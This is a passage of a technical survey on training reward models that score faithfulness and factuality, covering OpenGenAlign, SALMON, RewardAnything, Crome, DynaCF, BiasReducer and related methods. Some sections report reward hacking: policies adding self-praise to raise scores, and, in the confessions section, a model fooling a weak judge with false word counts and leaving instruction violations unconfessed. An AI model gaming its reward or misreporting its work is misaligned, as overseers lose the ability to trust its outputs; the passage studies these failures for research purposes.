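In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) also began with separate qualities but trained a single reward model. They collected answers from 12 language models on three tasks: answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data, and summarising BBC articles. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3 compared two models' answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness and verbosity. For question answering, it also compared whether the answers cited their sources. It then gave an overall preference, with instructions to put more weight on hallucination and comprehensiveness. The label was the majority of three such preferences.

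They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 33,000 of these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Its ranking matched o3's on 85.9% of held-out pairs (85.6% for summaries), compared with 78.1% for the best existing reward model they tried. Several of the existing models scored above 90% on RewardBench, a general benchmark, but below 80% on these pairs.

They then used the reward model to train two policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The table shows how often o3 preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's.

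| Policy | Task | New reward model | Best existing reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Summaries | 88.6% | 75.0% |
| Llama 8B | All three tasks | 87.7% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3B | Summaries | 80.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3B | All three tasks | 81.1% | 71.6% |

o3 supplied the training labels, the test labels and these verdicts, so the results mainly show that the reward model learned o3's taste. That taste was reasonable, as o3 agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81% of 300 pairs. There is also some evidence that does not involve o3. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the 3B policy's score rose from 28.5 to 39.3 when the reward model picked the best of four answers.

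These comparisons do not isolate hallucination. A policy could win most of them by writing fuller summaries that contain as many unsupported claims as before, and Zhang and colleagues do not report results for each quality. They do prompt o3 to judge each quality before giving its overall verdict, so a developer could train a reward model on the hallucination verdicts alone, though the answers would still differ in length and detail.

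### SALMON: naming the quality in the input

Training a new reward model for each quality requires new labels. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, instead trained one reward model that takes written principles as input along with the prompt and answer, so changing the principles changes which qualities it scores.

To make the comparisons, the starting policy writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. The same model then judges which answer better follows each principle on a list. The strength of its preference under principle $p$ is the gap

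$$g_p=\log P(\text{A}\mid p)-\log P(\text{B}\mid p)$$

averaged over both orders of presentation. Each training example for the reward model includes a random selection of principles, some of them replaced by negative versions. The principle with the largest gap, in either direction, decides the label.

In an invented example, summary A is *The council will close the Mill Road library in March.* Summary B is *The council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library in May because visits have fallen, saving £200,000 a year.* Suppose the gaps are 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for concision, both favouring A, and −2.0 for detail, favouring B.

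| Principles in the example | Deciding gap | Better summary |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, concise | 0.8 (accuracy) | A |
| Accurate, detailed | −2.0 (detail) | B |
| Accurate, not detailed | 2.0 (detail, reversed) | A |

The same two summaries appear with both labels, so a reward model can fit the data only by using the principles. But in the second row, the summary with the wrong month wins under a set of principles that includes accuracy. One wrong detail will often produce only a small gap in accuracy, which any principle with a more obvious difference will outweigh. Teaching accuracy reliably would require some examples that list accuracy as the only principle.

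A negative principle is not always the opposite of the positive one. The negative version of the "concise" principle describes an answer that would "circumvent directly addressing the task". A long-winded answer that does address the task fits neither principle, so a label that only reverses the gap for concision will be wrong for such answers.

During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model three randomly chosen principles for each prompt. The policy learned to raise its score in ways such as praising its own answer at the end or offering general advice instead of a solution. They added a written principle against each of these behaviors, without retraining the reward model, and report that this worked well. Adding a principle takes little work, but someone has to notice the behavior first.

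On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true of the world, the share of truthful answers rose from 89% to 98% during reinforcement learning. Many principles were in use, so the honesty principles may not account for all of the gain. The final model still sometimes stated unverified information as fact. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited knowledge, and a written principle that directs the model to check facts doesn't add to that knowledge.

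### How closely reward models follow a stated principle

A principle also has no effect if the reward model ignores it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide the possible error in two. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in quality between two answers under the intended criterion $c$. Let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate under that criterion, and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ its estimate under the criterion it actually uses. Then

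$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|\le|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c|+|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right-hand side is the error in applying the correct criterion, and the second is the error from applying a different one. Stating the criterion in the model's input removes the second term only if the model applies that criterion.

To test this, Pitis and colleagues built over 20,000 synthetic examples in matched pairs. Each pair has the same prompt and answers but two different criteria, and the better answer changes with the criterion. A model that ignores the criterion can't beat chance. Existing models did better when given the criterion but sometimes didn't fully account for it. A 7B reward model fine-tuned on such examples outperformed GPT-4 Turbo.

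Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a newer reward model of this type from Qwen3-8B. It reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, writes its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four large language models ranked the answers for the test, and the team kept the rankings that two human annotators considered valid.

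| Reward model or judge | Pairs ranked correctly under unseen principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

Matching GPT-4.1 with an 8B model is a good result, although GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the four models that made the reference rankings, which probably raises their scores. This test is easier than the one with matched pairs. In the last row, a model that isn't given the principle still ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly, presumably because some answers are better under almost any principle. Including the principle adds about 15 points. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when the model didn't write out its reasoning, but writing it out makes each score slower to compute than an ordinary reward model's.

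The result closest to factuality comes from the RM-Bench benchmark, whose hard cases pair a correct, concise answer with a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. RewardAnything, given a principle that put factual correctness above style and length, chose the correct answer in 84.4% of hard cases and 89.4% of easy ones. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on the hard cases. An ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 89.3% on easy cases to 52.6% on hard ones.

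RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, so it doesn't test whether a summary is faithful to a document. Yu and colleagues trained a policy with a written principle as the only guide, but the principle was about refusing harmful requests politely. The approach looks promising for faithfulness because a developer could specify that true but unsupported additions count as errors, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

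### A fact-checker's score as the reward

The simplest option is to train no reward model and use an existing fact-checker. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an 11-billion-parameter entailment classifier, which estimates the probability that an article supports a summary. Their reward for a summary $y$ of article $x$ was

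$$R=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{supported}\mid x,y)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The logarithm makes large errors matter most. Raising the probability of support from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.1.

The T5 models were trained on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. For each system, three people rated each of 100 summaries, answering "no" if they saw even a slight problem.

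| Summaries | Supported, by the classifier | Supported, by people | Salient, by people | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (11B) | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Trained, $\alpha=0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Trained, $\alpha=0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |
| BBC references | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | – |

The gain in faithfulness is real, since human raters also saw it. Using the same classifier only to filter unsupported summaries out of the training data raised the share of summaries that people accepted to just 31.3%, while training with the smaller penalty raised it to 57%. The classifier, however, accepted 95% of the summaries produced after that training. Part of the gap arises because the human raters were deliberately strict. The classifier also often missed small additions, such as a name, number or job title, and a policy can't learn to avoid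 errors that its reward doesn't detect. Of 39 summaries that a majority of raters rejected, 28 contained such an addition, and the classifier had accepted most of them. Roit and colleagues suggest that it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the article.

The summaries also lost detail. With $\alpha=0.1$ they were 18% shorter than the starting model's. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the $\alpha=0.2$ run in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something more general. For example, a summary that had said two astronauts "landed in Florida" now said they "returned to Earth".

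People nevertheless rated the shorter summaries as more salient and more concise. In a one-sentence summary, an invented detail takes up space that the main point could use, so removing it can help. That may not hold for longer summaries, where readers expect details. The result also depended on the policy's size. A policy with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references.

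### Checking facts in advance

An entailment model can check a summary against a news article fairly quickly, in one forward pass. Checking an answer against all of Wikipedia is much slower. FActScore and VeriScore, two widely used fact-checkers for long answers, split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each claim and have a language model judge it. Reinforcement learning would repeat these steps for every answer the policy writes.

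In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) do the searching before training starts. The base model writes eight answers to each question, and a smaller model extracts their claims. A large model then checks each claim against Wikipedia and marks it as supported, refuted or undecided. Once duplicates and trivia are removed, the supported claims become a checklist for that question. A truthfulness scorer is also trained on the supported and refuted claims, using the label on each claim rather than comparisons. It rates a new claim between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

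The main part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{facts}}=\kappa R_{\text{recall}}+\gamma R_{\text{precision}}+\mu R_{\text{truth}},\qquad \kappa+\gamma+\mu=1$$

$R_{\text{recall}}$ is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the share it gets right among the checklist items it addresses. $R_{\text{truth}}$ is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise bad formatting and excessive length.

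| Reward | Time per answer, one step at a time | Time per answer, in parallel | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 198.1 s | 10.6 s | 52 |
| VeriScore | 234.5 s | 10.9 s | 33 |
| Checklist and truthfulness scorer | 57.3 s | 2.0 s | 0 |

Computing the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 with FActScore. The preparation took 20 hours, so at those speeds the time saved would make up for this after about 78 steps, and the run on the 14B model lasted roughly 400 steps.

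Li and colleagues also varied the weights, including training a policy on truthfulness alone. These results are for Qwen2.5-14B on LongWiki, a benchmark of long answers. Precision is the share of claims that evidence supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1.

| Weights (recall, precision, truth) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.661 | 0.435 |
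| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 |

With truthfulness as the only factual reward, precision was highest, but the policy gave little more than half as many supported facts as before. On another benchmark, LongFact, GPT-4.1 preferred that policy to the starting model in only 36.8% of comparisons, compared with 94.6% for the policy in the fourth row. Recall on LongFact, however, stayed slightly above the starting level. The checklist alone increased the number of facts on LongWiki and slightly lowered precision.

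Qwen2.5-72B judged claims for both the training data and the tests, so these precision figures are not fully independent of training. The scorer also trained mostly on supported claims. For the 14B model, its training data contained about 21 supported claims for each refuted one and left out undecided claims, which outnumbered the refuted ones by more than four to one. Wikipedia may have no evidence for or against an obscure made-up claim, which would leave it undecided, so the scorer may have seen few errors of that kind.

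All the tests used questions without a source text, so they concern factuality in the strict sense. A scorer that rates claims without reading the source can't measure faithfulness. The checklist could still work for summaries if it listed the main points of the source document.

### Sums, thresholds and separate outputs

Most of these rewards are combined with other terms in a weighted sum, so a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another. The longer library report, for example, makes six points: the Tuesday vote, the closure, the month, the fall in visits, the savings and the move of staff to Park Street. We can define faithfulness as the share of a summary's claims that the report supports, and completeness as the share of the six points that the summary gets right.

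| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness | Equal weights | Completeness if faithfulness is at least 0.9, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only that the library will close | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Gives the closure, the reason and the savings | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Makes all six points but gives the wrong month | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |

With equal weights, the summary with the error scores higher. The second summary scores higher only if faithfulness gets more than two-thirds of the weight. A threshold on faithfulness rules out the summary with the error whatever its other scores are, and completeness still counts among the summaries that pass.

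But a threshold gives no credit for partial progress. The algorithm that Li and colleagues use compares several answers to the same prompt and gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. If every summary in a group fails the threshold, it can't favor the one that came closest to passing. A small error by the fact-checker near the cut-off can also turn a good score into zero. For length, Li and colleagues use a gradual penalty instead, which starts after 850 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 2,048.

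The nominal weights can also be misleading, because a score's influence on training depends on how much the weighted score varies among answers to the same prompt. If every answer gets nearly the same faithfulness score, even a large weight on faithfulness will change little. The factual terms above lie between 0 and 1, but the score of an ordinary reward model has no fixed range. Giving such a score a weight of 0.1 doesn't limit it to a tenth of the influence unless the scores are already on a common scale.

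Developers can also set priorities before there are any scores to combine. In the labels for the legal reward models described earlier, faithfulness came before correctness and completeness in deciding each pair. With RewardAnything, developers put the order of priorities in the principle. Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked better.

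A more radical option is to reward the single quality in a separate piece of text. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a report after its main answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut.

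The policy might learn to fool this reward model as well, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to get a high reward. Suppose a coding task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Cheating then has the higher expected reward. When the model reports on what it did, a lie might again have a 50% chance of success, but the model can instead point to exactly how it cheated, which is easy for a judge to verify. If that convinces the judge more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

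An experiment with a weak judge supports this. A model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by printing false word counts after its sentences. Yet its reports, which the same judge scored, became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. That figure appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the missed confessions happened because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

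For summaries, the equivalent would be a list of the claims the model could not find in the source. This would avoid the pressure to leave out details, because the summary itself would not earn a faithfulness reward. But the list would report errors without preventing them, and a summariser that has misread the source may fail to list the resulting errors.

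## Keeping length, style and other qualities out of the reward

Developers can use weights and thresholds to balance qualities only if each score measures the quality it is named after. If a faithfulness score also rises with length, it rewards length whatever weight the developer gives the score. This problem comes from the training comparisons, which several different rewards often fit equally well.

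### Two rewards that fit the same data

Suppose a reward model can detect only two properties of a summary, its factual errors and its number of words. The difference between the scores of two summaries is then

$$\Delta r=a\,\Delta f+b\,\Delta \ell$$

where $\Delta f$ is how many fewer errors the first summary has, $\Delta \ell$ is how many more words it has, and training has to find the weights $a$ and $b$. Suppose also that the better summary in every comparison has one error fewer and five words more. The weights (2, 0), which score only facts, give a difference of $2\times1=2$. The weights (0, 0.4), which score only length, give $0.4\times5=2$. Both assign every correct label a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13, and so does any mixture with $a+5b=2$.

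If one summary is five words longer than another and has one more error, the first reward gives it a 12% chance of being better and the second gives it an 88% chance. Another million comparisons of the original kind would not help to choose between the two rewards.

Training still settles on one pair of weights. Gradient descent from zero changes each weight in proportion to the difference it multiplies, here 1 and 5, so it reaches a gap of 2 at about $a=0.08$ and $b=0.38$. That reward gives the longer, less accurate summary an 86% chance of being better. If we count length in tens of words instead, the same procedure ends at $a=1.6$ and $b=0.8$ and ranks the two summaries correctly. The outcome depends on how strongly each property shows up in the model's inputs, not on which one the developer had in mind. In a real language model, length is much easier to detect than a wrong month.

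One added comparison is enough to separate the two candidates:

| Added comparison | Label | Loss with (2, 0) | Loss with (0, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, one error fewer | Better | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Five words shorter, one error fewer | Better | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Five words longer, same errors | Tie | 0.69 | 1.13 |

(The loss for a tie is the average over the two possible labels, so it can't go below 0.69.)

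All three additions favour the reward that scores facts, but they constrain the weight on length differently. The same-length pair shows that facts matter but doesn't constrain the weight on length, because its $\Delta\ell$ is zero. Matched pairs, whether they come from RLCD's closely worded prompts or from near-identical summaries, therefore don't teach a preference for length, but they also don't remove one that the model gets from elsewhere. Pairs in which the shorter summary is more accurate do remove it. If they are as common as the original pairs, the loss is lowest at $b=0$ for any $a$. A tie also pulls $b$ towards zero.

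*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) discusses the general problem, in which the reward recovered from data may differ from the intended one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly proves that when labellers don't attend to everything, comparisons alone can't separate what they value from what they notice, even with a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) adapts three conditions from causal inference that are enough to recover such effects. One of them, positivity, requires roughly that every relevant combination has some chance of appearing in the data. The example violates it because a short accurate summary is never compared with a long inaccurate one.

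### Crome: rewriting one attribute at a time

Crome, developed mainly at Google DeepMind and described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), produces the missing comparisons in bulk. It distinguishes between causal and spurious attributes of an answer. Causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the answer's quality. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, only accompany quality, perhaps because a writer who is careful with facts also likes bullet points. The link between factuality and quality should hold whoever writes or labels the answers, but the link with bullet points may disappear when the writer changes. Crome requires a list of only the causal attributes, which is convenient because nobody could list all the spurious ones.

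Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 general comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash listed five attributes that matter and what raises or lowers each. It then rewrote the worse answer to improve one attribute, or the better answer to damage one, with instructions to preserve everything else. An improved rewrite counts as better than its original and a damaged one as worse, so, as in RMBoost, knowing which answer is the rewrite does not reveal the label. They used another prompt to check that each rewrite had changed the intended attribute and left the others alone.

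The second kind of training pair is a tie. The program takes any two answers to one question, attaches both to an unrelated question, and labels them as equally good. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any difference in their scores must come from something like length or tone. In the library example, the program would attach the March and May summaries to a report of a football match, which supports neither summary.

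For a faithfulness reward, this could help with planted errors that a model can spot without the source. For example, "visits have risen" is an implausible reason to close a library, whether the summary is paired with its own source or with the football report. Labelling the two summaries a tie when they are paired with the football report penalises any score difference that comes from plausibility alone.

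Crome's loss adds the two kinds of pair together:

$$\text{loss}=-\sum_{\text{labelled}}\log\sigma(\Delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, and Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would reward large differences, but its text makes the intention clear.)

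Before training, they filtered the new pairs with a baseline reward model trained on the original comparisons. They kept a pair only if the baseline's probability was more than 0.2 away from the label, counting a tie as 0.5. For example, they dropped a pair if the baseline gave its label a probability of 0.85, but kept it if the probability was 0.7. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original. Like adversarial filtering of planted errors, this rule tends to keep informative pairs but also mislabelled ones.

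The ties have a gap that the filter does not close. Suppose a reward model multiplies everything by relevance:

$$r=\text{relevance}\times(a\times\text{facts}+b\times\text{length})$$

With an unrelated question, relevance is near zero and the two scores are equal, so the ties fit perfectly for any value of $b$. The model can therefore still reward length in every relevant answer. Srivastava and colleagues nearly concede this when they explain that the ties teach a model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A tie between two summaries of the same source, with the same facts but different lengths, would not leave the model free to reward length in this way.

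### How much Crome gained

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs. The pairwise models read two answers together and pick one, while the scoring models are ordinary reward models. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers taken from other questions.

| Category | Pairwise, plain | Pairwise, RRM | Pairwise, Crome | Scoring, plain | Scoring, RRM | Scoring, Crome |
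|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The abstract reports an average gain of up to 5.4 points, and 13.2 points in the best category. With this base model, only the pairwise version achieved gains of about that size. The scoring version beat RRM by 2.0 points, entirely because of safety, and was 3.3 points worse on hard chat. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it gained 5.5 points in a single run.

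Crome also did well on reWordBench, which tests reward models on inputs altered by paraphrasing, stray punctuation, irrelevant text and similar changes. The benchmark had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description. The scoring version of Crome reached 69.8%, against 65.7% for RRM and 61.5% for plain training. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below RRM (74.8%) and plain training (74.6%). A small loss would be expected if the original labels partly reflect style and Crome had stopped predicting that part.

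The ties contributed to these results, since every version of Crome with ties was more robust than a version trained only on the one-attribute rewrites. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench. Another kind of tie, closer to the one in the library example, did best on reWordBench. For this kind, Gemini rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content but keeps the worse answer's style, and the rewrite and the better answer then count as equal.

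The choice of rewriter also mattered. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced the stronger model in naming the attributes and writing the pairs, the pairwise version's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell by about half, from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method contributes something beyond the rewriter's knowledge, which seems right.

In a best-of-N test with 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the answer chosen by the pairwise Crome model in 45% of cases and the one chosen by RRM in 22%, and the rest were ties. This is good evidence that Crome gives a better general reward. None of these tests measured whether an answer was faithful to a supplied document.

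### Can one attribute be changed alone?

A theorem in the paper explains why it might be enough to name only the causal attributes. Let there be $k$ causal attributes, $\ell$ spurious ones and $m$ rewrites, and let every attribute be either present or absent. If each rewrite flips one causal attribute and leaves every spurious one unchanged, the error in the estimated weights grows roughly in proportion to

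$$\frac{1}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}$$

Increasing the number of spurious attributes from 100 to 10,000 only about doubles the logarithm. These attributes matter so little because they are the same in both answers, so their direct effects cancel.

But cancellation, like the same-length pair, leaves the weight on length undetermined. The theorem therefore assumes a fitting method that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data, which sets an undetermined weight to zero. Ordinary reward-model training has no such rule, and Crome's training data also include the original comparisons, in which length may well predict the label.

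The assumption that spurious attributes stay unchanged is also doubtful. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some of them change with the causal ones and are very hard to separate, which is why they added the ties. In their worked example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and Gemini is told to improve only the accuracy of the worse answer. The rewrite explains the greenhouse effect and adds claims about darker surfaces absorbing more sunlight and about evaporation. It grows from 64 words to 96 but still passes the automatic check. The damaged version of the better answer, which says that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", stays about the same length.

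So the damaged rewrite isolates accuracy fairly well, but the improved one brings back the original problem, because the better answer is both more accurate and longer. Crome's general reward partly offsets this by also training on conciseness, where the better answer is usually the shorter one. A developer who kept only the accuracy pairs would lose that offset.

The example also bears on the other assumption, that a model can name the true attributes. Gemini listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The last two are close to the formatting and length that the paper treats as spurious elsewhere. They are reasonable here because the user asked for a table, so the same attribute can be causal in one case and spurious in another. For a faithfulness reward, the developer decides which attributes are causal, and clarity is not one of them.

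Crome trains a single score on all five attributes and the original preferences, so it produces a general reward model trained partly on pairs that differ in one attribute. Adapting it to judge only faithfulness would mean dropping the original preferences, keeping the pairs that differ in accuracy, and relabeling pairs that differ only in clarity or format as ties. Srivastava and colleagues did not train such a version. It would depend even more on rewrites that change only the intended attribute, because a summary rewritten for clarity that also corrected a date would be labeled a tie even though it is more accurate.

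### DynaCF: discounting comparisons that depend on style

A developer can also keep the comparisons unchanged but give some less weight in training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tests a reward model during training by making small edits to the better answer in each pair. Simple rules remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or tone down confident phrases. The method gives a pair less weight if the model's preference depends heavily on such features.

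Let $m$ be the current gap between the better and worse answers' scores, and $m_k$ the gap after edit $k$ of $K$. The sensitivity of the pair and its weight in the loss are

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu F,\qquad \text{weight}=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

where $F$ is the share of edits that reverse the preference and $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversal. Suppose the gap is 1.2 and removing the bullet points from the better answer reduces it to 0.8. With that one edit, the sensitivity is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. If the gap had fallen to −0.1, the pair would have kept only the minimum weight of 0.1.

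Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard cases pair a correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one.

| Reward model | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| 4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| 8B, ordinary training | 90.3 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| 8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

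Guessing would score 50% on the hard cases, so DynaCF brought the smaller model from preferring the elaborate wrong answers to having no preference. The gains were also smallest, at 0.8 to 1.9 points, on mathematics and code, where correctness is clearest. These results suggest that DynaCF reduced the bias towards style more than it improved the detection of errors.

The timing of the tests made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity only once, before training, the 4B model's overall accuracy dropped to 66.4%, lower than with ordinary training. They explain that an untrained reward model hasn't yet formed the preferences the edits are meant to expose. Measuring throughout training gave the best result and required about 12% more computation. Adding the edited answers as extra training pairs, still labelled as better than the worse answer, lowered average accuracy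 over three benchmarks from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how much weight the extra pairs received.

Reweighting can't add information that the comparisons lack. If the better summary in every pair has one fewer error and five more words, DynaCF lowers every pair's weight equally, and the data still can't separate accuracy from length. The method helps when some pairs separate the two better than others. Suppose 90 pairs differ in both accuracy and length, and 10 differ only in accuracy. Reducing the weight of each of the 90 pairs to 0.1 lowers their total weight from 90 to 9, while the other 10 pairs keep a total weight of 10.

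DynaCF's editing rules would also need to be stricter for summaries. An edit must preserve every number in mathematics and code, but in ordinary text it only has to keep a word overlap of 55%. An edit could therefore delete the £200,000 from a library summary and still pass as a change of style. A faithfulness reward should change when an edit changes a figure, but DynaCF would then discount the pair.

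### BiasReducer: editing a finished reward model

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with DynaCF, changes only the weights $w$ of the reward head, after the reward model has been trained. In most reward models, the network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers $h$. The reward head then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$, so $r=w\cdot h+b$.

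It covers seven named attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). A small extra network learns one signal for each, using measured differences between answers and, for all but hedging, rewrites that raise or lower the attribute. A further signal absorbs changes common to all the rewrites, so that traces of rewriting don't pass for an attribute. (RATE, a method for evaluating reward models, handles such traces by rewriting twice.) BiasReducer then finds the direction $C$ in which $h$ tends to move when the attribute's signal rises, and removes some of that direction from the head:

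$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda=1$, the reward no longer correlates with the signal on the source data. For each attribute, Liu and colleagues choose the $\lambda$ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out preferences by more than 2 points. For a new dataset, the program ranks the seven edits by how strongly the reward varies with each attribute in that dataset and how much each edit changes the scores. The ranking uses the dataset's answers but not the record of which ones people preferred.

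The table shows mean accuracy for five reward models. The RRM column gives the results of further training with that method.

| Benchmark | Original | RRM | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard cases | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The first two benchmarks don't distinguish a neutral reward from one with the opposite bias. Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a rule that always picks the shorter one would score 100%. Always picking the plainer answer would also score 100% on the hard RM-Bench cases. BiasReducer can overcorrect into the opposite bias because it allows $\lambda$ up to 2, and in one reported case it set $\lambda$ to 1.5 for length. An average of 50.8% is too low to suggest much overcorrection,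 but the 18-point gain doesn't measure better judgement.

The reinforcement-learning results are more persuasive. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward lengthened its answers from an average of 274 words to 331, and the share that Claude Sonnet 5 judged needlessly verbose rose from 53% to 74%. With the edited reward, answers averaged 285 words and 58% were judged verbose. Their rated quality was also higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29 under the original reward. For a Llama model, quality was the same under both rewards, but verbosity was 55% with the edited reward and 70% with the original. The test used only 100 prompts and did not rate factual accuracy separately.

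An edit can also remove part of the target quality. Suppose $h$ contains two numbers, for facts and length, and the head weights them (2, 0.4). If the two are uncorrelated in the source data, $C$ is (0, 1) and the edit gives (2, 0), as intended. But suppose accurate answers also tend to be longer, so that $C$ is (0.5, 1). Then $w\cdot C=1.4$ and $C\cdot C=1.25$, and the new weights are (1.44, −0.72). The reward now gives facts less weight and penalises length. This happens because the edit makes the reward uncorrelated with length, which doesn't require the reward to ignore length. When accurate answers tend to be longer, a reward that favours accuracy can be uncorrelated with length only if it also penalises length.

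The 2-point limit protects overall preferences, not factuality in particular. For a faithfulness reward, a developer could instead set the limit on pairs with planted errors. The learned signals are also imprecise. Their average correlation with the measured attributes was 0.55, or about 30% of the variance, though this was higher than the 0.26 for an unsupervised version.

### What the reward head reveals about the rest of the model

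BiasReducer depends on finding directions in $h$ that correspond to attributes. In *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the inside of reward models, Nadaf (2026) gives reasons to be careful about what such directions mean. Because the head is a weighted sum, the reward splits exactly into contributions from each of the network's components. Nadaf compared these contributions with the results of a causal test called patching, which replaces one component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the other answer, reruns the network, and measures how much the score changes.

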